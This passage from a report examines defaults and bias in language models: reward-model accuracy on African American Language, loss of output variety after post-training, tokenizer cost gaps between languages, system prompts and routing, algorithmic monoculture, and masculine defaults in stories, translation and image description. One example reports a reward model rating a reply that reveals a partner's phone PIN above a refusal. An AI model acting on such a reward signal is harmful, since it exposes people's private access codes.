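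More raters per reply can also reveal disagreements that a small panel would miss. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 ratings for each of 750 replies to open-ended requests. Reward models' scores matched the average human rating less closely where the raters disagreed most and where they thought the replies were about equally good. This is partly a statistical effect, since correlations weaken when the items differ little. In practice, a reward model may still score one of two equally good replies higher, and reinforcement learning will then amplify the difference.

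### Reward models and African American Language

Mire and colleagues tested whether reward models score replies equally accurately in two varieties of English. They took 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply, and used software to rewrite them with the grammar and spelling of African American Language. They checked how often 17 open reward models gave the better reply the higher score. Average accuracy fell from about 78% to 74%, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

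One of the prompts asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. In the White Mainstream English version, a reward model correctly scored a refusal above a reply that gave out a PIN. In the rewritten version, it scored the reply with the PIN higher.

All 17 reward models also scored replies in mainstream English above those rewritten in African American Language, even when the prompt was in African American Language. Training with such a model would steer the assistant towards mainstream English. The study of chatbot users mentioned earlier found that some African American users prefer this. But the reward models' lower accuracy on text in the dialect is harder to defend, because it makes the training signal less reliable for that text.

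The reward models' scores may partly reflect awkward text produced by the rewriting software. In earlier research, African American Language speakers rated the output of one of the rewriting tools only about 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated. On these, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American Language higher and two showed no significant difference. But most of these texts were social media posts with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score.

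The evidence for lower accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general dislike of the dialect. It also comes from open models available by early 2025, because outsiders can't test the reward models inside commercial labs.

### How much variety post-training removes

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose between two options, with a 70% chance of the first and a 30% chance of the second. GPT-4o chose the first every time. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it answered 42 in 78% of cases. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of cases.

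Raising the temperature would not have fixed this. For some of the splits the researchers tested, the model favored one option so strongly that recovering a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows a maximum of 2. Yet the model correctly described the 70/30 distribution when asked to do so in a single reply. It still has the information about the less common option, but a user who asks for one answer won't see it.

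Comparing models before and after post-training is more informative than the weighted coin test, because GPT-4o is an old model and few people need a chatbot for that task. Jang and colleagues measured how far the models' answers were from the requested split, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (a complete mismatch). After post-training, the average error rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for a Llama model, from 0.20 to 0.45 for a Mistral model and from 0.20 to 0.54 for a Qwen model. Mistral's developers describe a process that used example answers but no reinforcement learning from human feedback, so preference training can't be the only cause of the increase.

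In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) located the losses more precisely by comparing versions of Olmo 3 saved after each stage. They collected 16 replies to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's variety.

| Stage | Reasoning version | General assistant |
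|---|---|---|
| Training on example answers | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety remaining | 38 | 34 |

Most of the loss of variety came from training on example answers. The reasoning version, whose examples came from only two other models, lost the most at this stage and had little variety left for preference training to remove. The general assistant started from the reasoning version but regained some variety after training on examples from more sources. The two columns are therefore not independent experiments, but they suggest that the source of the examples matters as much as the training method.

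On most tasks, the final models' vocabulary was at least as varied as the pretrained model's, but they used it to express similar ideas. The variety of ideas fell especially sharply on PRISM's value-laden prompts, by 78% in the reasoning version. Karouzos and colleagues caution that their measure can't show whether any viewpoints disappeared, or which ones.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

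Jiang and colleagues carried out the best-known study of uniform answers. They took 100 open-ended requests from a collection of 26,000 that people had sent to a chatbot, and gathered 50 replies to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they reported in detail. They compared the replies by the similarity of their embeddings. In 79% of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Replies from different models were also alike, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models wrote that time is a river.

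Replies to the same request are bound to share a topic and much of their vocabulary, which raises their similarity scores. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of reply pairs expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, still scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs did, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The similarity is real, but it looks larger than it is because the original study used replies to unrelated requests as its baseline.

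The critics' own data still show a strong default. They collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models, including some from 2026, and 80.5% of them used a river. Across 12 topics, one model's replies had an average similarity of 0.805, so the problem persisted in newer models. But time was among the least varied of the 12 topics, so it is a poor example of how models usually behave.

No comparison has yet settled whether models are more uniform than people. Human writers might also choose the river metaphor often, since it is ancient. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowd workers, but suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions.

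Rewording the request helped somewhat. When the researchers told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify. But the number of different ideas did not rise significantly, and the researchers did not test whether the metaphors were any good.

### When one answer is better

Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues found that the pretrained Olmo model solved 56% of a set of school mathematics problems on a single attempt, while the finished reasoning version solved 93%. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the lost variety on one programming test, but 83% on a test of following instructions. A user who asks how to raise a child may lose something when answers become less varied, but variety is no help to someone who asks for the boiling point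 of ethanol.

Even in creative work, a model's outputs can become more uniform while each user gets a better result. Post-training removed about 63% of the variety in Olmo's short stories, yet an AI judge preferred the post-trained model's stories to the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons. A person who asks for one bedtime story gets a better one, and only someone who reads many would notice how similar they are.

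Preference training can also overturn a majority pattern from the web. Suppose a pretrained model refers to an unnamed engineer as "he" 80% of the time and "they" 20%, and 70% of raters prefer "they". With β at 0.2, the formula for preference training reduces "he" to about 5%. This is the same sharpening as before, but here it reverses the masculine default. The result is still one-sided, with "they" used about 95% of the time, but many people would consider it fairer.

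Reinforcement learning reduced bias in OpenAI's tests of user names by a factor of 3 to 12, but the improvement may not extend to signals the training did not target. Haq and Saldías cite earlier research by Hofmann and colleagues on models trained with human feedback, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models described African Americans in positive terms when a prompt stated their race, but still made negative judgements when only the dialect suggested it.

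## How shared models, tokenizers and settings spread the same defaults

Users almost never interact with a trained model directly. Software splits their text into pieces, a company adds instructions and safety rules, and a router may choose which of several models answers. Each layer contains an assumption about the user, and users can change only some of these assumptions.

| Layer | What it assumes about the user | Who can change it |
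|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | The user writes in a language that was common in the developer's sample text | The developer, usually only with a new model |
| System prompt | The user wants the length, tone and rules that the operator chose | The operator |
| Safety rules | The user might be a child, or might misstate why they want something | The developer, and the operator in part |
| Routing | The message and the subscription show which model the user needs | The company, and some paying users |
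| Memory | What the user said in the past still applies | The user, if the product offers controls |
| Default persona | The user wants to talk to a friendly professional | The operator or the user |

### How a tokenizer learns its pieces

A language model receives text as tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A common English word is usually one token and a rare word is several. Developers choose the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before pretraining. They can't easily replace it later, because the model learns a separate set of numbers for every token.

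Most developers build the vocabulary with a method called byte-pair encoding:

1. They gather sample text and store it as bytes, the small units in which computers keep text.
2. A program counts which two neighbouring pieces occur together most often.
3. It joins that pair into a new piece and adds the piece to the vocabulary.
4. It repeats the count and the merge until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, often 100,000 pieces or more.

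In English text, "t" and "h" soon merge into "th", and then "th" and "e" into "the". If the sample is mostly English, most of the merges produce English words, and words in other languages stay split into fragments, even though nothing in the method itself favours English.

Some scripts also take more bytes than others before the tokenizer merges any. UTF-8, the usual encoding, stores an English letter as one byte but a character of Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, as three. The greeting "namaste" takes 7 bytes in Latin letters and 18 in Devanagari.

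### What the extra tokens cost

Researchers measure the difference by running the same text through a tokenizer in two languages:

parity ratio = tokens for the text in a given language / tokens for the English version

If the price per token is the same, someone whose language has a ratio of 2 pays twice as much for the same content. The context window, which limits how much text a model can handle at once, holds half as much. Replies take roughly twice as long because a model writes them one token at a time.

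The best-known early measurement is *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa, Torr and Bibi, 2023), which found that token costs varied by a factor of 2 to 15 across languages, according to *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026). *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia and colleagues, 2023) extended an earlier comparison of English and Japanese to 21 more languages and found that unequal prices were widespread.

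The gap has since narrowed a great deal for some languages. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) gives these ratios for Hindi, Marathi and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English that people usually type in Latin letters:

| Tokenizer | Hindi | Marathi | Hinglish | Pieces in vocabulary (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.78 | 5.04 | 1.36 | 100 |
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 1.57 | 1.82 | 1.28 | 200 |
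| Qwen2.5 | 4.43 | 4.61 | 1.36 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.81 | 3.00 | 1.34 | 129 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.79 | 2.14 | 1.33 | 131 |
| Sarvam-105B (from an Indian developer) | 1.31 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 262 |

A larger vocabulary doesn't guarantee a lower ratio. Qwen2.5 has more pieces than Mistral-Nemo, yet its Hindi ratio is more than twice as high, presumably because its developers trained the tokenizer on text with less Hindi. With GPT-4's tokenizer, Hindi speakers could avoid most of the extra cost by typing Hinglish, which gave them a financial reason to give up their own script. That saving is much smaller with OpenAI's newer tokenizer.

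Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of the company's announcements, lists GPT-6.1 Terra at $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. If Terra has the same tokenizer as GPT-4o, which uses 1.57 times as many tokens for Hindi as for English, a job that costs $6 in English costs about $9.42 in Hindi. A context window of 128,000 tokens would hold only as much content in Hindi as about 81,500 tokens hold in English. Outsiders can't make this calculation for Claude or Gemini, because Anthropic and Google don't publish their tokenizers.

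Small differences between ratios may only reflect the choice of translation. *Inherited Weights* (2026) compared 31 languages using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and two Brazilian Portuguese translations of it scored 1.22 and 1.15 with the same tokenizer. The choice of translation can't explain a ratio of 1.57, let alone 4.78. A low ratio can also be misleading. Some tokenizers replace a long passage in an unfamiliar script with a single "unknown" token, so the language seems to need few tokens when the model has lost the text. A tokenizer that uses too many tokens for English also looks fairer than it is, because the English count is the denominator.

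Other scripts have hardly benefited from the improvements. *The African Language Tax* (2026) tested four tokenizers on N'Ko, a script for the Manding languages of West Africa, and all four needed almost nine tokens per word. In the paper's scenario of a busy chatbot, moving from OpenAI's newer tokenizer to Google's Gemma 4 cut the yearly bill from about $1.63 million to $175,000, almost entirely because Gemma's price per token was lower. A business in Bamako may therefore save more by switching to a cheaper supplier than by using a better tokenizer. But an English-language competitor would get the same discount, so the relative disadvantage would remain.

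A developer could also drop the learned vocabulary and train a model on raw bytes, as Google did with ByT5. This removes the influence of the sample text, but a Devanagari character still takes three bytes.

A high token ratio doesn't show that a language also gets worse answers. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tools for evaluating tokenizers, comes with a warning that its fairness measures capture token costs, not differences in what models can do. Worse answers do often go with a lack of training text. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested more than 50 models in 30 languages and found that translation quality closely followed a language's share of Common Crawl, with a correlation of 0.86 on a logarithmic scale. The shares ranged from 41% for English to 0.0001% for Fijian. It also found that the quality gap was narrowing with each generation of models. Scarce text can produce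 both a poor tokenizer and a poor translator, so the correlation doesn't show how much harm the tokenizer does by itself.

### What companies write down about unstated details

A company can't change a tokenizer without retraining, but it can rewrite its instructions to a model within hours. Some companies publish these instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI alone sets the rules at the top two levels, called root and system. Developers who build products on the models come next, then users. Guidelines come last, and a model may drop them because of context alone. OpenAI puts as many defaults as it can at this level, so a user who opens with "yooooooooo" gets a casual greeting without asking for one. The company accepts that its defaults "will not work for all users and contexts".

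Several examples in the document deal with things a user has left out:

- **Place.** Asked about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume Rochester, New York, and invite the user to correct it. OpenAI counts it as a mistake to ask first whether the user means New York or Minnesota. Rochester in England doesn't appear in either reply, though the invitation covers it.
- **Gender.** Asked what questions to put to a nurse before a procedure, the model should write "your nurse" and avoid "her". This costs nothing in English. In Spanish the word for nurse is itself masculine or feminine, so the model has to pick one or write both.
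- **Language.** If a user who has mentioned living in the United States asks whether all lives matter, the model should say yes and add that some people have used the phrase to reject the Black Lives Matter movement. A user who asks in Korean should get a plain yes. Language is a reasonable clue to location, but a Korean speaker in Los Angeles would miss the explanation.

These examples show what OpenAI intended in October 2025, when the company said its models did not yet fully comply. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. According to Releasebot, the revision added guidance on memory and personalization, changed some defaults and retired most of the detailed advice on style.

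OpenAI also limits how far a national version may differ. Its *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) announced a pilot of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that follows the local curriculum. Localization may change language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. This rule is a sensible defence against a government that wants a flattering history of itself, but it doesn't settle the tipping problem. Spanish tipping customs are the same wherever the user is, and the model still has to guess which country the user has in mind.

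Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts for two versions of its Fable model. In the newer one, Anthropic tells Claude to keep answers brief and explain in outline unless the user specifically asks for depth. Users who don't know they can get a longer answer may never ask for one. daily.dev reports that the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 told the model to prefer acting over asking clarifying questions. This saves time, but it also means that more answers depend on the model's assumptions.

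The Fable prompt lets Claude reproduce song lyrics and poems first published before 1929, which looks like an American default. American law also measures the copyright term from publication for works of that age, while most other countries measure it from the author's death. T. S. Eliot published *The Waste Land* in 1922 and died in 1965, so the poem is free to copy in the United States but remains in copyright in Britain through 2035.

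The published prompt doesn't include everything Anthropic has told Claude. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Willison found that instructions for memory and other features come in separate, unpublished blocks. The public prompt's lack of a rule about nationality or gender is therefore weak evidence that no such rule exists.

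### Safety rules, routing, memory and persona

Companies enforce safety rules through training, the system prompt and separate programs that screen requests or answers. They often write these rules on the assumption that some users lie. Anthropic's system prompt instructs Claude to decline to reproduce lyrics even when a person pastes them in line by line and describes the song as their own. This stops people from getting lyrics by falsely claiming a song, but it could also inconvenience a songwriter who wants the second verse typed out. OpenAI's system-level rules can vary with a user's age, and neither developers nor users can override them.

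A company that routes users between models assumes it can tell from a message or an account which model a person should get. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT was sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to models better suited to handle them. Such a router has to recognise distress, which people express differently across languages and cultures. The notes don't cover how well it works across languages.

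Routing depends more openly on what users pay. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, only paying users could choose a model themselves. In October 2026 the company made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans. On the Plus and Pro plans, it changed only the backup model that takes over when a user reaches the message limit. ChatGPT's default tone can therefore depend on what a person pays. This difference in treatment is unrelated to names or dialect, but it may well follow national income.

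Memory lets a model replace a general assumption with a personal one. In an example from the *Model Spec*, a user asks for the roster of the Giants. Without context, the model should ask which team the user means or cover the possibilities, since there are Giants in San Francisco, New York and Tokyo. If its memory shows that the user supports San Francisco, it should give that team's roster. This assumes that the user still supports the team and that nobody else is using the account.

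The default persona is the manner a model uses when nobody has asked for another. OpenAI wanted its assistant to sound like a colleague rather than a close friend, and to assume that users' long-term goals include learning and self-improvement. Users can change the tone through a menu, but OpenAI also changes it for everyone, as in January 2026, when it rewrote the personality instructions for GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational.

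### Algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists call it an algorithmic monoculture when many organisations rely on the same algorithm, by analogy with a field planted with a single crop. One danger is a sudden failure that affects them all at once. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a monoculture can do harm even without such a failure.

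In their model, two companies hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with a shared algorithm or with its own human evaluator, and every ranking contains some errors. The companies choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available. If both use the algorithm, the second company gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own evaluator instead, it would get a fresh opinion of the remaining candidates, including any good ones the algorithm had underrated.

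If a shared hiring algorithm is slightly more accurate than a human evaluator, each of two companies may do better by adopting it, whatever the other does. Yet if both adopt it, they may together make worse hires than if both had kept their human evaluators. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under conditions that hold in many standard models of ranking errors.

Later work suggests the average loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to pose a serious risk to overall welfare, though it did not settle whether this holds in other models of monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) pointed out that companies could share an ensemble, a system that combines the outputs of many algorithms. In its simulations, a shared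 ensemble led to slightly better hires than many separate algorithms did, and a single ordinary algorithm led to the worst.

This is a good argument about the average quality of hires, but an applicant whom the ensemble misjudges will face the same misjudgement at every company.

### How many people does everyone fail?

Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, named this outcome homogenization: the extent to which the same individuals or groups get bad outcomes from every decision-maker. Their measure compares how often everyone fails a person with how often that would happen by chance:

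homogenization = share of people failed by every system / product of the systems' separate failure rates

Suppose three products each fail 10% of their users. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail the same person is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. If all the failures have one shared cause, such as a model that can't follow a certain dialect, the chance is 10%. The middle row of the table shows the case where a shared cause accounts for half of each product's failures.

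| Cause of the failures | Failed by all three | Failed by at least one | Homogenization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.1% | 27.1% | 1 |
| Half shared | 5.0% | 19.2% | 50 |
| Fully shared | 10% | 10% | 100 |

Among a million people who try all three products, a fully shared cause of failure raises the number with no working alternative from 1,000 to 100,000, while total failures stay at 300,000 in every row. Fewer people experience any failure when the cause is shared, so a company can't detect this problem from average satisfaction, and most users might report that the products work well.

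Bommasani and colleagues proposed that systems which share components, such as training data or a base model, are more likely to fail the same people. In tests on standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably had this effect. It was generally larger for individuals than for groups, so an audit that compares only men with women, or one ethnic group with another, could miss much of it. Results for shared base models were mixed. How developers adapted a model to its task made a significant difference, so two products built on one model need not fail the same people. These experiments predate modern chatbots, and researchers have applied this measure of shared failure far less to products that people rely on.

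### Whether competition or a central fix solves the problem

No single model serves everyone, so a person who gets a poor answer from ChatGPT can try Claude, Gemini or an open Chinese model. Switching helps less if these models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, and also examined how models matched CVs to job descriptions. Because two good models often agree simply by both being right, the researchers looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they picked the same wrong answer. On a question with four options, two models that chose wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The researchers found that errors were substantially correlated, and more so among the more accurate models.

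Some of that increase may come from the questions. As models improve, the questions they still miss probably include more with a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. When the key is wrong, two models that give the same correct answer are counted as sharing an error. Exam questions also have correct answers, while defaults often concern things with no single correct answer. Models from different companies gave similar responses there too, mostly comparing time to a river. Competing developers draw on the same web crawl, and some train their models on other models' answers, so a second opinion from a rival company's model is less independent than the number of brands suggests. It can still catch some mistakes, because the models' errors are correlated but not identical.

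The other objection is that a shared model is easier to correct than thousands of human advisers. A company can update one model overnight, but someone would have to retrain each adviser. OpenAI's notes include an example of both the harm and the repair. On January 10, 2026, the company accidentally reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time for users who had chosen the "Extended" setting, and on February 4 it restored the setting for all of them.

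But a repair reaches everyone only if the company makes it in a layer that everyone shares. Anthropic's changes to its system prompt apply to its own apps, not to products that other businesses build on Claude. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it left the model available to developers, whose customers could still get its old defaults. Someone at the company also has to notice the fault first. Users in Madrid might have complained about the tipping advice, but a person who gets a worse answer than another user cannot see the other user's answer.

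## Masculine defaults in what models write and see

If a request mentions a hairdresser without giving the person's gender, a model might follow the stereotype and write about a woman, or follow a masculine default and write about a man. For a firefighter, both lead to a man, so tests that use only male-dominated jobs can't distinguish the stereotype from the default. Tests that use female-dominated jobs, or characters with no job, are more informative.

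### Stories about talking animals

Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026), in *Neutrality Bites*, had six models continue a story about a talking animal. In the opening, the animal said "I must go to the river" (or the farm, kitchen or store), and the text ended as the animal arrived. Each model wrote 50 continuations for every combination of seven animals, four places and two or three temperature settings, which made 23,800 stories. Software then found the pronouns that referred to the animal.

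The animal had no gender in 57.2% of the stories, because the model called it "it" or kept repeating "the bear". The animal was male in 40.6% and female in 2.2%. The last column of the table excludes animals without a gender.

| Writer | No gender (%) | Male (%) | Female (%) | Female share of gendered animals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 1 |
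| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| All models, river only | 65.6 | 31.6 | 2.8 | 8 |
| People, river only | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 25 |

The people in the bottom row were 1,327 volunteers, recruited through the data journalism site The Pudding, who completed almost the same prompt but only with the river setting. In river stories, the models made a smaller share of animals male than people did, and they made animals female only about a fifth as often. Finkley and colleagues report a sixth, but they compared the human answers with model stories from all four settings.

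People's writing leans male too. In Walsh's earlier survey of 300 popular children's books, as summarized by the University of Washington (2026), the majority of the 13 most common animals were usually male, and more than 90% of the wolves and frogs were "he". A model could easily learn this habit from such books. But the models differ too much for shared source material to be the whole explanation. GPT-5.1 made 65% of its animals male, compared with 40% for GPT-4o, an older model from the same company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, and these could lean either way.

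### Does neutrality erase women?

Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers try to guard against bias by training models to avoid gender. They argue that this backfires, because female characters nearly vanish while many male ones remain. In the university's summary, Walsh says the companies have "basically erased female animal characters".

The most neutral models don't always write the fewest female characters, so the table doesn't support the simplest version of this argument, that neutrality removes them. Olmo 3, the most neutral, wrote more female animals than GPT-5.1, the least neutral. When Olmo used a gender, it chose female almost as often as people did. Mistral Medium was also very neutral, but it wrote only nine female animals in 4,200 stories, all of them cats.

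Models wrote a smaller share of female animals than people did, partly because they left more animals without a gender. In the river setting, people gave 53% of the animals a gender and the models gave 34%. If a quarter of the models' gendered animals had been female, as was the case for people, 8.7% of all their animals would have been female, but only 2.8% were. The models' greater use of neutral language therefore explains a little under half of the drop from the 13.4% of animals that people made female. The rest comes from how rarely the models wrote "she" when they did use a gender.

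The models also left gender unspecified more often for some animals than for others. They gave no gender to 89% of cats and 36% of dogs, while people gave none to 53% of cats and 43% of dogs. Cats were the animals people most often made female, so the models avoided gender where a female character was most likely. But people made 16% of cats and 13% of dogs female, and a difference that small can't explain much.

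A better test would run the same prompts on versions of one model saved after each stage of training, as Karouzos and colleagues did when they measured variety in Olmo 3. The argument would be stronger if "she" declined faster than "he" as "it" became common. It would also help to know whether children picture a bear called "it" as male, which the study didn't test. The prompts carried no information about the user, so any harm here is representational.

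### Languages that force a choice

Spanish, French and Italian often require a gender where English leaves it open, as in the earlier Spanish example of the nurse. Translating from English into these languages is therefore a natural test of a model's defaults.

Basque has no grammatical gender, and its pronouns are the same for men and women. In *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026) used 15 systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google Translate, to translate 1,827 Basque sentences about people's jobs into Spanish and French. They then compared the results with employment figures for the Basque Country. Every system favoured masculine forms. Women are 96.5% of housekeepers there, yet the translations made housekeepers masculine more than 20 times as often as men's share of the job would predict. For hairdressers, 86% of whom are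 women, the figure was about seven times.

Stereotypes still had some influence. Nurse was the only occupation for which several systems consistently used mostly feminine forms. Across all occupations, the share of feminine forms rose with women's actual share of the workforce, with a correlation of 0.49 for GPT-5's Spanish and 0.19 for Claude's. *ConGA* (2026) found a similar masculine default in translations from English, where two systems used masculine forms far more often than feminine ones for people whose gender was unstated.

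In Spanish and French, the masculine noun is also the conventional form for a person whose gender is unknown, so using it isn't always a mistake. Murillo and colleagues compared the translations with employment figures, and by that measure a human translator following the usual grammar might also have scored badly.

The mistake is clearer when the original text states the gender. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, gave three English-to-Italian systems sentences in which "he" or "she" showed a worker's gender. They also used pairs of sentences that differed only in the pronoun, and counted a pair as correct only if the system got both right, so a system that made every worker male would score zero on the pairs despite being right about all the men.

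A follow-up, *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026), tested Llama 2 and two translation models built on it. The study added sentences with "they", which leave the gender open. The last column gives the masculine share of the translations of these sentences, excluding those whose gender the software couldn't identify.

| System | Correct for men (%) | Correct for women (%) | Both sentences in a pair correct (%) | Masculine when gender is unstated (%) |
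|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 70.1 | 20.6 | 6.1 | not tested |
| NLLB-200 | 79.6 | 41.8 | 30.2 | not tested |
| mBART | 83.2 | 46.5 | 38.5 | not tested |
| Llama 2 | 80.8 | 23.3 | 13.1 | 85.3 |
| TowerBase | 78.4 | 22.6 | 12.3 | 85.6 |
| TowerInstruct | 72.9 | 52.0 | 36.7 | 75.2 |

Only the last column measures a default in the strict sense. The others show how hard the default is to correct. None of the first three systems produced the feminine word for a mechanic whom the sentence called "she", although all three could switch the word for a librarian from feminine to masculine. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025), even models adjusted to reduce bias used only masculine words for a mechanic of unclear gender in Spanish, French and Russian.

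TowerBase is Llama 2 with further pretraining for translation, which did not reduce the masculine default. TowerInstruct was also trained on instructions, and its default was weaker. Accuracy rose by 29 points for women but fell by about 5 for men, so some of the improvement was a shift from one gender to the other. These models are small and years behind current ones, but the Basque results show that GPT-5 still had a masculine lean.

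### Masculine generics in French

French speakers often use a masculine noun for a mixed group, as in *les étudiants* for students of any gender. Linguists call this a masculine generic. Because this masculine default is part of the language, a model can reproduce it while writing correct French.

In *Man Made Language Models?*, Doyen and Todirascu (2025) gave six models, mostly from 2024, 10,000 everyday French requests that contained no masculine generics. About 28% of the answers used at least one, but many answers didn't mention people at all. Among those that did, the rate was roughly 69% to 76%, and answers written by people fell in much the same range.

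As a share of individual nouns for people, masculine generics were slightly less common in the models' answers (54% to 59%) than in two sets of human answers (61% and 65%). This suggests the models copied ordinary written French without exaggerating its masculine default. Both the models and the human writers almost never used inclusive forms such as *vendeur(euse)*, which covers both a salesman and a saleswoman.

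When the request contained a masculine generic, 79% of the answers did too. Part of this increase comes from the topic, since a question about students gets an answer about students. But the masculine share of nouns for people also rose, to between 77% and 80%, so models also seem to follow the user's wording.

The convention may be harmful because readers do not always take it as neutral. Doyen and Todirascu cite a 2008 experiment in which French and German speakers tended to read masculine plurals for groups such as social workers as referring to men, even for jobs with a female stereotype. English speakers, whose nouns had no gender, followed the stereotype of each job instead.

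### Images of people whose gender is hidden

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) tested four small open vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The test used 60 pictures of faceless or obscured workers for each of 15 occupations. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. The fourth, LLaVA, described 80% of delivery drivers as male.

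The researchers then asked the models to guess, in one word, whether the person was male or female. This table gives the range across the four models for some of the jobs.

| Occupation | Women's share of US workers (%) | Images called male (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7 | 58–88 |
| Florist | 66 | 82–88 |
| Nurse | 87 | 33–58 |
| Hairdresser | 92 | 88–97 |
| Babysitter | 93 | 72–97 |
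| Preschool teacher | 97 | 40–73 |
| Makeup artist | 98 | 12–40 |

The models seem to combine stereotypes with a strong lean towards "male" that only a few female stereotypes overcome. Stereotypes alone would have made most of the hairdressers women, while a masculine default alone would have made the makeup artists men. Neither explains well why the models called pilots female more often than hairdressers, so something in the pictures themselves probably mattered.

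The pictures are also the experiment's main weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash, an image generator, made them, and one person checked that they had no visible signs of gender. If the generator tended to draw faceless hairdressers with short hair or broad shoulders, "male" would be a reasonable guess from the picture. The researchers repeated the test with real photographs and got similar results, but only for construction workers and nurses.

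Forcing a guess can also make a slight lean look extreme, as a low temperature setting does. The percentages therefore show how consistently the models lean male, not how strongly. Few users ask for a one-word guess about a stranger's gender, and the researchers present the question as a probe, not as typical use.

### What a model encodes and what it outputs

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also measured gender associations inside the models. A vision-language model divides an image into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, which it recalculates at every layer of the network. The researchers converted these numbers into the form the model uses for words. For each patch, they then found the 20 closest entries in a balanced list of male and female words:

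score = (female words − male words) / 20

A patch with 14 female and 6 male neighbours scores 0.4, and one with only male neighbours scores −1. An image's score is the average over the 5% of its patches with the strongest associations. As a check, the researchers scored scenes without people, and the results were close to zero. Adding a man or a woman to a scene moved the score in the expected direction where the person was added.

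For hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, the scores leaned female in the middle layers but fell sharply towards the last one, and the usual answer was "male". For firefighters, the scores leaned male throughout. No job that leaned male internally had "female" as its usual answer. Cleaners also leaned male internally, although 86% of them are women, so the loss of a female association in the later layers can't explain every "male" answer.

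The pictures had no correct answer, and the female association inside the model could come from the flowers or the clothes, so it doesn't show that the model had identified a woman and then hidden this. Changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink, for example, more than doubled the female score. But the associations do seem to affect the output. Adding a female direction to the numbers in the middle layers changed a "male" answer to "female", while a random change of the same size did not.

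In a version of Qwen2-VL without instruction training, the female association also faded in the late layers, though less sharply, so the pattern probably began in pretraining. Instruction training made the pattern somewhat stronger in Qwen2-VL but weakened the masculine default in TowerInstruct, so its effect seems to depend on the model and the task. When the researchers gave Qwen2-VL only the name of a job, without a picture, the female association for nurses and florists grew towards the final layers, so the same model can lean towards the stereotype in text and towards men in images.

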